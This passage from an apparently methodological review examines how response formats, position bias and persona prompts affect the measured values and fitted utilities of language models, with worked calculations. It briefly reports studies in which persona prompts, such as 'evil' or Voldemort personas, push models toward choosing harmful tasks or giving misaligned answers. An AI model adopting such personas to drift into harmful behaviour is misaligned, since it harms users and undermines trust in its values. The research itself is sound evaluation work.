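| Forced choice | Forced choice | Very different between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
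| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The pattern arises largely because neutral answers are dropped before the values are ranked, to avoid widespread ties. In the stated comparisons, this removes pairs on which the model has at most a weak preference. Under forced choice, those pairs would have added wins and losses that could easily depend on wording or order, so the ranking is less noisy without them.

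The same rule can remove most of the dilemma data. If a model answers "it depends" to 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 are left for ranking 16 values. Those 150 are also a biased sample, because they are the dilemmas lopsided enough for the model to choose a side. Its choices in them may depend more on the details of the dilemmas than on its general priorities.

Dropping neutral answers also discards information about how often the model chose one value over the other. Each value appears in 150 stated comparisons, against 15 opponents in two orders and five wordings. Suppose one value wins three of these and ties the other 147, while a second value wins 120 and loses 30. With ties dropped, the first wins 100% of its remaining comparisons and the second wins 80%, so the first ranks higher. If the same answers are scored with a tie as half a win, the first gets 51% and the second still gets 80%,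 so the second ranks higher.

The rise to 0.7 also suggests that forced choices are not only artefacts. If the forced decisions in the dilemmas were only noise, a ranking built from the model's firmer stated preferences would not predict them. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models tended to show higher agreement in this condition (a Spearman correlation of 0.58, p = 0.02). The evidence for that trend is weaker than this result suggests, since the Pearson correlation was 0.42 and not statistically significant.

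### Turning a model's output into an answer

Even with a fixed prompt, researchers must choose how to turn the model's output into an answer. They can read the probabilities of the option labels, restrict the output to valid options, or let the model write freely and use a model to classify the text. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods. Ten open-weight models predicted real people's answers to political surveys in the United States and Germany from a description of each person.

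Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options, and either labelled them or gave only their full text. They measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 when they read the probabilities of the first token, 0.74 when they restricted the output, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. The noise floor for the same models and personas can therefore vary widely with the method used to read their answers. For models with one to three billion parameters, kappa did not exceed 0.34 with any method, so these models were unreliable however their answers were read.

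First-token probabilities can mislead because a model may begin with "My answer is" instead of an option. But supplying that phrase in advance raised kappa for the largest models only to 0.32. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used answer probabilities, so the bias toward option A that they found may overstate the bias in larger models' written answers.

Free text also has measurement problems. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 configurations of open-weight models the same 5,144 situations in several formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in both orders, and wrote their own. For the 17 configurations with complete data, Chetvergov and colleagues ranked ten basic values from each kind of answer. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free text, and 0.43 for ratings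 and free text.

Some of that drop may come from how the text was scored. One automated scorer detected a value in 53.1% of the written answers, while another detected one in 97.1% and usually found several. Human annotators agreed only moderately on 200 of the texts, with a kappa of 0.415. The models' choices were more consistent. All 17 configurations that met the study's criteria preferred their own earlier text when Chetvergov and colleagues offered it alongside ready-made alternatives, though this could reflect style as well as values.

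Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods, not the models, produce much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with correct answers, using 12 prompt templates for each set. On a set of school science questions, they scored the open-weight models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model instead judged whether Gemma 2's written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

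The argument fits Ahnert and colleagues' results for label probabilities. It could also explain the very low consistency scores Kamal and colleagues found when they reordered the options. It does not explain why the models Röttger and colleagues tested gave contradictory answers when the wording changed. Those models almost always gave a valid answer, and "agree" and "disagree" express opposite views. Even in free text, with an accurate judge, GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 propositions under some of the ten prompts and disagreed with them under others. Mistral did so with 10. Both counts were lower than with listed options.

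Hua and colleagues also retested the version of Mistral that contradicted itself on political propositions. When a judge graded its answers, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.01 across reworded prompts. The contrast suggests the model was more stable on facts than on opinions, but accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. In their hand-checked sample of newer models' answers, the same model answered 27% of questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others.

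Misread output also doesn't explain the neutral-option result, since the two versions differed in whether the scale had a midpoint. Mahajan and colleagues' correlations do depend on scoring, but through the decision to drop neutral answers. Hua and colleagues' remedy is also harder to apply to values than to facts, because their judge compares each response with a correct answer, and questions about values have none.

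### Persona effects that appear only under forced choice

Changes to order, labels and equivalent wording belong in the noise floor, but adding a neutral option changes the question. A forced choice shows which way the model leans when it must choose, while a neutral option also lets it report no preference. A model that picks one country under forced choice and "no preference" when that option is available has not contradicted itself. Counting the difference as noise would raise the noise floor and could hide persona effects that are stable within each format. Writing a blog post is likewise a different task from rating a proposition. A study can use a single response format, provided that researchers measure both the noise floor and the persona effect with it.

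Under forced choice, a persona effect can exceed the variation caused by prompt format and still not be a change in values. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told a model that a user either liked or avoided risk and had no preference about something unrelated, such as bright or muted colours. The model then had to choose between a bright orange phone case and a grey one for that user. For two options, they measured the persona effect as the difference in the probability of choosing either one. They calculated it separately for each option order and set of labels.

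Across five open-weight models, changing the unrelated trait moved the probability by more than 0.15 in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test cases. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference instead of neutrality, the share was at most 3.6%. When asked directly, the models could usually report correctly that the user was neutral, even though their choices shifted.

These shifts were systematic. In 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where both versions of the prompt produced a shift above 0.15, the shift went in the same direction whether the prompt stated a lack of preference or did not mention the subject. More samples or option orders would therefore confirm the effect. The persona prompt does affect forced choices, but a shift under a prompt stating that the user has no preference does not show that a risk-loving user prefers orange.

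A neutral option does not always solve the problem. When Ren and colleagues added one, either the unwanted shifts remained large or, in one model, the response to the intended trait fell to 13–29% of its original size. A persona effect that disappears when a neutral option is available may therefore have reflected a weak preference, or the option may have suppressed a real difference.

Running each persona in both formats helps to distinguish these cases. Let c be the share of comparisons in which the model commits to an answer when it could stay neutral, and d the share of those answers that favour x over y. Counting neutral answers as zero, the net preference for x is

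net preference = c(2d − 1)

Suppose a model without a persona chooses x or y, rather than a neutral answer, in 20% of comparisons and favours x in 60% of those choices, for a net preference of 0.04. One persona raises the share of non-neutral answers to 80% but still favours x in 60% of them. Another keeps that share at 20% but favours x in 90% of them. Both have a net preference of 0.16, although only the second changes the balance between x and y. Dropping the neutral answers would miss the first persona's effect, and a forced choice gives only one probability, which cannot separate the two effects.

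If the model stays neutral under every persona whenever it can, a difference under forced choice shows only how each persona breaks ties. That difference matters when a deployed model must pick one of two options, but it supports claims only about those decisions, not about values more generally. The case for a value shift is stronger if the persona effect also appears with a neutral option or in free text, and exceeds the noise floor there. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities entirely from forced choices, so those utilities have the same limit.

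## How stable fitted utilities are when the format changes

Mazeika and colleagues base each utility on far more answers than a questionnaire collects about a single statement. The model answers each forced choice 20 times at temperature 1, ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other. The share of those answers that favour an outcome is the estimated probability that the model chooses it.

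The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, of which Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965, or about 7%. They began with a random set in which each outcome appeared in two pairs, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then added pairs in batches of 500, refitting after each batch. They favoured pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. The final fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

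They tested the utilities by using them to predict choices on random pairs left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time. The model was also decisive. On average, 90.3% of its answers on a pair favored the outcome it chose more often. A simulated respondent that flipped a coin scored 50.3% and 58.7% on the same two measures. The second figure is above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly.

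The comparison shows that GPT-4o's answers are not independent random noise, but it does not show what the model's ordering is based on. A model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would be perfectly consistent, and its utilities would predict nearly all of its choices.

### Five changes of format

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with five kinds of change to the prompt. They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean. They altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They reworded the question. They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y. They also put the question after a long software task from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real programs.

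For each kind of change, they correlated the fitted means from every pair of versions. They present the results as heatmaps and describe the utilities as stable in all five tests for both models. Changing the temperature also made little difference, with correlations above 0.99. The number of samples per prompt mattered more, especially for GPT-4o.

In the software test, they also tracked seven outcomes through ten successive stages of the task. GPT-4o-mini's utilities drifted with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which they consider minimal. If those slopes are per stage, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 over the whole task, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. That is small compared with the gap between a catastrophe and a gift, but because 500 outcomes share the scale, it is enough to move an outcome past many others in the ranking.

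Each heatmap also has a row for a random baseline, whose utilities are drawn from a normal distribution. Two unrelated sets of 500 numbers have a correlation close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so chance cannot explain a high correlation between formats. But it is easy to beat this baseline, because the outcomes include an asteroid devastating the Earth and a 10% fall in global poverty, which almost any two respondents who understood the text would rank the same way. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

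A persona study needs two other correlations for comparison. The first is between two runs of an identical prompt, which shows how much agreement sampling noise allows. The second is between sets of utilities that should differ, such as those of the politicians Mazeika and colleagues had a model simulate. A format effect is small if the correlation between formats is close to the first and well above the second.

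The five tests cover only two models from one company, and each test changes only one feature of the prompt at a time. All of them keep the forced choice and average over both orders, so they do not measure order effects.

They also do not vary what the model assumes about the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt does not set a common starting point. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to news of a cure. A persona could also change such assumptions. A model playing a billionaire might rank "You receive $10" lower because the persona is already rich, even if the value it places on money has not changed.

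### Stable rankings with unstable comparisons

Fitted utilities should change less with format than answers to single questions do. Each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, so roughly 720 answers affect its utility, and a reversal in one pair moves it only slightly. By contrast, a single changed answer can noticeably move a Political Compass Test score. Averaging over both orders of each pair also removes much of the bias toward options in one position.

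The correlation between formats is high for a further reason, which is that the outcomes differ so much in value. Suppose that each fitted utility is the sum of a stable part, with variance V across outcomes, and an independent error with variance s² that changes with the format. The correlation between two formats is then

r = V / (V + s²)

With V = 1 and s = 0.2, the correlation is 0.96. If the stable utilities of two outcomes differ by 0.2, each format puts them in the wrong order with probability 0.24, so two formats disagree about their order 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 36%, of the time. For normally distributed utilities, the share of all pairs that change order between two formats is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. This share is 9% at a correlation of 0.96, or about 11,000 of the 124,750 pairs, and still 4.5% at a correlation of 0.99.

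Most of those reversals involve outcomes that are nearly tied, but a high correlation can also hide a large change on one topic. Suppose a new wording raises the utilities of ten outcomes about AI rights by two standard deviations and leaves the other 490 unchanged. If the ten were otherwise typical, the correlation would again be about 0.96, and a researcher interested in AI rights who looked only at that figure would miss the change.

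Exchange rates between lives are especially exposed to this problem. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + c

If two countries have the same slope a, the model is indifferent when the ratio of lives equals exp((c₁ − c₂)/a). A shift in one country's utility curve therefore multiplies the exchange rate. With an illustrative slope of 0.2, a shift of 0.46 changes the rate from 1:1 to 10:1, which is roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o between American and Japanese lives. Because such small shifts change the ratio so much, high correlations across hundreds of varied outcomes provide little evidence that it is stable.

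A more basic question is whether one set of utilities can describe a model's choices even when the format stays the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of items in sets of 50. Two tasks were factual, such as comparing the populations of cities. The other two asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The study used four wordings, both orders of each pair and random labels for the options.

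They tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If the model chooses i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, then it should choose i over k at least as often as the larger of those two shares:

P(i over k) ≥ max( P(i over j), P(j over k) )

The models broke this rule more often than expected from a single ordering with equal noise on every item, even when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time (p < 0.01 for every model and task). Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may combine several orderings, each consistent in itself. On the car dilemmas, the estimated number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figure is less certain because their method recovered five orderings less reliably in simulated data.

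The test does not provide direct evidence against the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because they allow each outcome to have its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.05, 0.05 and 4. The Thurstonian formula gives a 94% chance of choosing the first over the second, but only a 69% chance of choosing the first over the third. These probabilities break the rule even though the outcomes have a single ordering.

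A cycle is harder to explain with a single ordering, because a Thurstonian model always favours the outcome with the higher mean. Chawla and colleagues describe a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from their largest models, so a single ordering may be a good approximation for those models but a poor one for others. If a model switches between orderings, a new format could change how often it uses each one, which would shift the fitted utilities even if the orderings stayed the same.

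### Does always choosing "A" mean indifference?

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and used "A" as a default. On other pairs where neither option was clearly preferred, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B".

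They also found that utilities predicted many models' choices better after they averaged the choices over both orders of the options, so that a model that always picks A counts as evenly split. They take this as strong evidence that order effects reflect indifference and do not undermine the underlying preferences. Critics objected that position affected some comparisons more than content did, which suggests that the preferences are weak.

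The car example fits both views. Let d be the utility of x minus the utility of y, and let b be a fixed bias towards the option listed first, which is labelled A. Without noise, the model chooses x if d + b is positive when x is listed first, and if d − b is positive when x is listed second. It therefore answers "A" in both orders if the utilities differ by less than b, and follows its preference if they differ by more. So GPT-4o could have had a definite preference between $3,000 and the car and still have answered "A" twice.

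If the noise in the comparison is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the probabilities of choosing x are

P(x when first) = Φ(d + b)

P(x when second) = Φ(d − b)

The table shows the results for a gap of 0.5 in favour of x.

| Position bias b | P(x when first) | P(x when second) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

In this model, averaging always gets the direction of the preference right, since the average is above 0.5 exactly when d is positive. But it understates the preference's strength. With a bias of 3 and ten samples in each order, there is a 94% chance that all 20 answers will be "A". The result would then be a tie, although the model would choose x 69% of the time without the bias.

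Averaging improves the fit whether the model is indifferent and defaults to one letter or has a real preference as well as a letter bias, so the better fit does not settle the dispute. In the first case, averaging turns default answers into ties, and in the second, it cancels most of the bias. Comparing how often the model answers "A" in each order is a more useful test. An indifferent model with a default letter would answer "A" equally often in both orders, while a model with a utility gap of 0.5 in favor of x and a bias of 1 toward "A" would answer "A" 93% of the time when x comes first and 69% of the time when y does.

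### Testing for preferences behind the order effect

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models chose the better of two colours for a child's room or, acting as hiring managers, the stronger of two résumés. Yin and colleagues call a preference fragile if the order of the options hides it at temperature 0 but it appears in repeated answers at a higher temperature. They selected pairs in which neither option won consistently.

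An option's position had a very large effect on whether the model chose it. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 98% of the time when both were attractive and 21% of the time when both were harsh. With résumés, it always chose the first candidate when both were excellent and always the second when both were weak. Claude 4 Sonnet's preference for the first colour reversed in a similar way, from 91% to 2%. A single fixed position bias is therefore too simple a description of these models, because the direction of the bias depends on how good the options are.

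They then collected 600 answers for each pair, split equally between the two orders. If the models had been indifferent, each option would have won about half the time. One option won significantly more often in eight of 12 colour pairs and five of 12 résumé pairs. Most differences were small, such as 56% to 44%, and the largest was 66% to 34%. So order effects hid a preference in some pairs, and the remaining pairs are consistent with indifference or with preferences too weak to detect.

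A comparison of male and female candidates shows the two influences together. With fairly good résumés, GPT-4o-mini usually chose the second candidate. When the woman came first, it chose her 40.6% of the time, and when she came second, 93.8% of the time. The gap and the bias can be recovered by inverting the formulas above:

d = ½ [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

b = ½ [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing the woman when she comes first and second. They give a preference for the woman of 0.65 and a bias towards the second position of 0.89. Without the bias, the model would choose her about 74% of the time, compared with the observed average of 67%. The estimate is rough because the figures combine several professions and names. Still, a researcher who always listed the woman first would have reported a slight preference for men.

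Yin and colleagues warn that averaging over orders can give every option the same score when the bias is strong. They recommend repeating questions at a higher temperature so that a hidden preference can appear. Mazeika and colleagues already sample ten answers per order at temperature 1, but that may not be enough for a pair with a strong bias. They also select pairs with similar utilities, so order effects are probably more common in the data they fit than among random pairs. The pairs in *Fragile Preferences* are even less typical, so its results are weak evidence of how often position decides a choice between very different outcomes.

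Order effects appear to be smaller in some newer models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study that includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, reports that listing an option first raised its share of answers by only 2.1 percentage points in an initial screening. For 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same, even though 12 were given with the options in reverse order.

GPT-5 mini was the main exception in later tests. It favoured the last option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no, but the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words. Researchers therefore cannot use a model's position bias in one response format to correct its results in another.

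### Personas that change only the position bias

A persona prompt might also change position bias without changing any utility. Suppose a model has a utility gap of 0.5 in favour of x and no position bias, and a persona gives it a bias of 1 towards the first option. If a study always lists x first, the share choosing x rises from 69% to 93%, and the persona seems to strengthen the preference. If the study always lists x second, the share falls from 69% to 31%, and the persona seems to reverse the preference.

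Asking in both orders and averaging the results reduces the apparent effect to a fall from 69% to 62%. The remaining effect looks like a small loss of decisiveness. This loss would barely lower the correlation between the two sets of utilities if the bias were similar on every pair.

Reporting the two orders separately avoids the confusion. With the persona, the shares of 93% and 31% give a gap of 0.5 and a bias of 1, so the preference is unchanged. The calculation needs enough samples to estimate both shares, and it fails when either share is exactly 0 or 1. At temperature 0 this nearly always happens, and a fragile preference then looks the same as indifference.

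## How far personas move elicited utilities

Persona prompts differ in how directly they specify a model's choices. Some describe the tasks that the persona likes and hates, some give only a famous name, and some add a single fact such as a nationality. More detailed prompts do not always have larger effects, and a large shift is not always towards the answers that the persona should give.

### Personas with stated task preferences

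Gilg and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They presented each pair in a random order and fitted a separate Thurstonian model for the default assistant, which had no persona prompt, and each of six personas. The personas were the evil persona, the slacker, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian who avoids whatever most people would choose, and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience.

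The table converts some of the correlations into the share of task pairs that two sets of utilities rank in opposite order, assuming the utilities are normally distributed.

| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Default and "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.975 | 7% |
| Mathematician and strategist | 0.51 | 33% |
| Default and evil | −0.146 | 55% |
| Slacker and evil | −0.27 | 59% |

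Of the seven personas, the mathematician and the strategist were the most similar to the default, and the slacker and the evil persona were the least similar. The evil persona's correlation with the default was −0.146, which is close to what two unrelated rankings would produce and far from a reversal.

The correlation of 0.975 is the most direct baseline available for these shifts because it comes from the same model and the same kind of choice, and the only planned difference between the two runs is the control persona. It therefore reflects both sampling noise and any effect of adding a persona prompt. The control run covered only 200 tasks, but if those were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.967 to 0.981. Noise of this size cannot explain a correlation of 0.51 or a negative one.

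The control run does not show how format affects the utilities. In that run, Gilg and colleagues did not compare the two orders of each pair, change the labels or reword the question. They also did not reword the personas, so the baseline applies to the default assistant and not to Damien Kross. The control prompt is only five words long and describes what the model already is. A paragraph about a person with no particular preferences among tasks would be a stricter control, because it would also show the effect of adding a long description.

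To test how much the utilities depend on which tasks are in the pool, they removed each of the five source datasets in turn and refitted the default assistant's utilities to the remaining choices. The refitted utilities correlated with the originals at 0.931 to 0.990. This check reuses the same answers, so it adds no new sampling or format noise, but the high correlations make it unlikely that one dataset drives the whole ranking.

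The large shifts partly reflect how Gilg and colleagues chose the personas. They wanted personas that differed from the default and from one another, so they measured 15 personas on 500 tasks, grouped those with similar utilities, and took one from each group, treating a correlation above 0.75 as redundant. Measuring the chosen personas again on the full pool guards against differences that arose by chance in the first sample, but it does not make the personas typical. Of all 15, only the evil one correlated negatively with the default.

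The prompts also come close to stating the answers. The mathematician's prompt describes creative writing as feeling like a waste of time, and one of that persona's least preferred tasks was writing a scene for a romantic comedy. The slacker's prompt includes a preference for questions that can be answered in one sentence, and one of that persona's favourites was whether sharks are mammals. Much of the measured shift therefore shows that the model can follow a description of someone's tastes, not that it can infer them from a job or a biography.

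The slacker persona's prompt mentions only effort, but its three least preferred tasks were all harmful requests, such as how to hijack accounts. The default assistant also ranked harmful requests last. The persona may have kept the default's preferences on matters its prompt didn't cover, or the model may have judged these tasks to be hard work.

A model's choices can change without a change in its utilities. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas with different priorities among their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models played three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared good. A model given a persona that values the environment might still overuse a common resource because it looks only one round ahead. Abels and colleagues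 therefore estimated the weight on each priority together with habits such as planning only a short way ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random.

The estimated weights broadly followed the personas' priorities, but how closely depended on the priority, the model and the game. Preferences measured with standard behavioural economics questions did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games, although estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. A persona's effect on isolated choices may therefore be a weak predictor of decisions in which several priorities compete.

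### A ranking of values in the system prompt

Mahajan and colleagues tried to control such trade-offs directly. They put each model's own ranking of 16 values in the system prompt and told the model always to follow the higher-ranked value when two conflicted. The prompt also described how to compare the two actions in a dilemma. It assigned no character beyond "You are an AI assistant", so it isolates the effect of stating values from the effect of naming a person.

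The prompt often did not bring the models' choices closer to the ranking. A few small models, including Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly, but the correlation between stated and revealed values fell in many others, and consistently in the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Andy Liu and others, where a similar prompt improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. More values mean more conflicts to resolve, although the studies also used different scenarios.

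The scoring limits how much such a prompt can help. A value wins whenever it supports the chosen action, even if it did not influence the decision. Suppose privacy often supports the same action as truthfulness, which the model ranks first. Privacy would then win many dilemmas even if the model ranked it near the bottom, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly could still show a correlation below 1. However, this limit does not readily explain why the correlation fell.

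Because the models ran at temperature 0, a lower correlation means that the prompt changed some choices, though not towards the ranking. Testing a shuffled ranking or an unrelated prompt of the same length would help show whether the models were responding to the order of the values or only to the extra text.

### Famous names

A model may have learned a lot about a person named in a prompt, even if the prompt contains no instructions about values. Mazeika and colleagues simulated more than 30 politicians and party averages with Llama 3.3 70B. Their example prompt puts "You are Joe Biden" before the usual forced choice. The highest correlation between any pair's utilities was 0.98, for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing Democratic allies. The lowest was 0.13, for Sanders and Donald Trump.

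The correlation of 0.98 also provides a rough check on noise. Large random error in the fits would lower the correlation between any two politicians, even two with identical views, so a value this high suggests that little of the gap between Sanders and Trump comes from such error. It does not rule out a format effect shared by all the simulations, which would make every pair look more alike.

How surprising the positive correlation between Sanders and Trump is depends on which outcomes it covers. Mazeika and colleagues used the simulated politicians to analyse 150 US policy proposals, but the example prompt asks about saving a terminally ill child, an outcome from their general set. If the correlations cover the general set, some agreement is natural, because many of its outcomes are plainly good or bad. If they cover the policies, 0.13 seems high for two political opponents. The two may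 share some positions, or Llama's own preferences may influence both personas.

The correlations measure how far apart the simulations are, not whether they are accurate. Llama could exaggerate the differences between two politicians, or make two allies nearly identical by applying the same stereotype to both. Mazeika and colleagues also warn that Llama's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, so the simulated positions may be out of date. Checking their accuracy would require comparing them with the politicians' votes or statements on the same proposals.

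Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured persona adoption separately from value change. Their test suite, *Personascope*, gives a model 30 types of question, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The adoption score, from 0 to 1, measures how firmly the model claims to be the persona. The value drift score mostly measures how far the model moves towards harmful or misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for adoption and 0.64 for drift when a system prompt told it to be Voldemort and stay in character. When Berczi and colleagues induced the same persona with 32 biographical examples, it scored 0.48 for adoption and only 0.09 for drift.

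They also reworded the system prompt. Four versions that told GPT-4.1 to play the role throughout gave drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. With "You are Lord Voldemort" alone, adoption was still 0.85, but drift fell to 0.18. Drift therefore varies by 0.48 across wordings if the instruction to stay in character counts as part of the format, but by only 0.10 if it counts as part of the persona. Replacing a leading test question with an open one reduced the rate at which Voldemort justified his claims in character from 0.94 to 0.55.

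The bare name had much less effect here than in the simulations of politicians, but the tasks differed. Choosing between two listed outcomes is easier to do in character than giving harmful advice, which a model's safety training may block. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B often chose harmful tasks as Damien Kross, but in an example from Gilg and colleagues, it refused to play him when asked what makes a meaningful life.

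Models also differ in how readily they accept a persona. With the full Voldemort prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for adoption, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Haiku rarely refused the questions about its identity outright, but it answered as an assistant far more often than GPT-4.1 did. A persona effect measured on one model therefore does not reliably predict the effect's size in another.

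Berczi and colleagues used Marie Curie as a harmless control and found that the model adopted the persona deeply with almost no drift. This shows that taking on a persona does not by itself make a model more harmful. The model's values may still have changed, because the drift score would not capture a Curie persona that valued scientific discovery far more than the default assistant does.

### Countries and the accuracy of a shift

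A nationality is much less informative than a famous name about how someone would answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a 2026 study based on the World Values Survey, compared four prompts. One only translated the question into a country's language. The others said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as someone from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. Naming the country generally moved the model's answers more than translation did, but not always towards the answers people there gave.

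The cultural prompts that Khan and colleagues tested fit this pattern. The simpler one also told the model to convince readers that its answer came from a typical person in the country. That goal could encourage stereotypes, since a distinctive answer is more convincing than one that people everywhere might give. With this prompt, even the most accurate model's answers were 5.66 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The ratio for all five models was 6.14. With the optimised prompt, the ratios were 1.38 for the most accurate model and 1.94 for all five. These ratios measure accuracy, not how far the prompts moved the models' answers, because they do not use the models' answers without a cultural prompt.

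The higher ratio, 6.14, is hard to believe. With a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries, two countries would typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. A ratio of 6.14 therefore implies a gap of about 0.99 between the model and a country's average, nearly the full width of the scale from 0 to 1. Even a model that chose among the four options at random would typically be only about 0.4 from that average. The ratio could be this high if the scales being compared ran in opposite directions. The lower ratio, 1.94, implies a gap of about 0.31, or roughly one step on the scale, which is more plausible but still too large for an accurate simulation.

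The relation between size and accuracy can be written exactly. Let b be a model's answers without a persona, p its answers with one, and t the answers of the real group. If θ is the angle between the shift from b to p and the direction from b to t, then

|p − t|² = |b − t|² + |p − b|² − 2 |p − b| |b − t| cos θ

The persona brings the model closer to the group only if

cos θ > |p − b| / (2 |b − t|)

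Suppose the model starts at a distance of 1 from the group and cos θ is 0.4, so the shift is roughly in the right direction. A shift of 0.5 reduces the distance to 0.92, but a shift of 1.5 increases it to 1.43. The larger shift would pass a test against the noise floor more easily, even though it would represent the group less accurately.

More detailed descriptions may make country personas less dependent on wording. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, another 2026 study, built personas from short descriptions of values. Rewording the instruction to answer in character had only a modest effect on the average error against human survey answers, and the choice of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the descriptions made no significant difference. Individual answers could still have changed in ways that cancelled out in the average.

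### Single attributes and neutral roles

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied milder personas on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt changed one attribute of a person, such as tolerance for risk, and the model chose between two answers, A and B. Across 57 attributes, they measured the persona effect as the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Instruction tuning multiplied the average effect by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the model, and affected some attributes more than others. In OLMo-3, its first stage strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender.

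In a separate comparison with human surveys, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas sometimes matched the human answers less closely. Zhou and colleagues could largely correct this by making the model's probabilities less extreme, as the formula above would suggest for shifts that are too large. The correction did not fix errors in the order of the groups, such as when a model makes the wrong group more likely to agree.

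The effects of single attributes also depended on wording. In all six models tested without reference to their raw versions, effects fitted to one wording predicted answers under a new wording less well than effects refitted to the new wording. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for three versions of "You are a native speaker" in 12 languages. The main differences between answers given under this persona and answers written in the language itself had the same direction in all three versions, but their size and statistical significance varied.

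Khan and colleagues used roles that should not have affected the answers. Five models compared cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, while acting as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. On those three, the standard deviation of average ratings across roles was 0.29 to 0.37, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 across rating scales with four, five and six points.

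These roles are therefore less neutral than "You are a helpful assistant" appears to be for Gemma. One reason may be that the hiring manager's prompt mentions an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could favour letters with a long-term outlook. Role had its largest effect on long-term outlook, but asking for reasons before the rating had an even larger effect, 0.77 on a closely related measure. Khan and colleagues analysed role and answer format separately, so their results do not show whether the hiring manager would still differ from the career coach if both had to give reasons.

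## Experiments that vary persona and format together

Separate experiments on personas and formats cannot show which matters more. They often use different models, questions or units, and even when these match, the size of a persona effect can depend on the format. The table gives invented average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for two personas under two instructions.

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
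|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 4 | 3 |
| Persona B | 2 | 3 |

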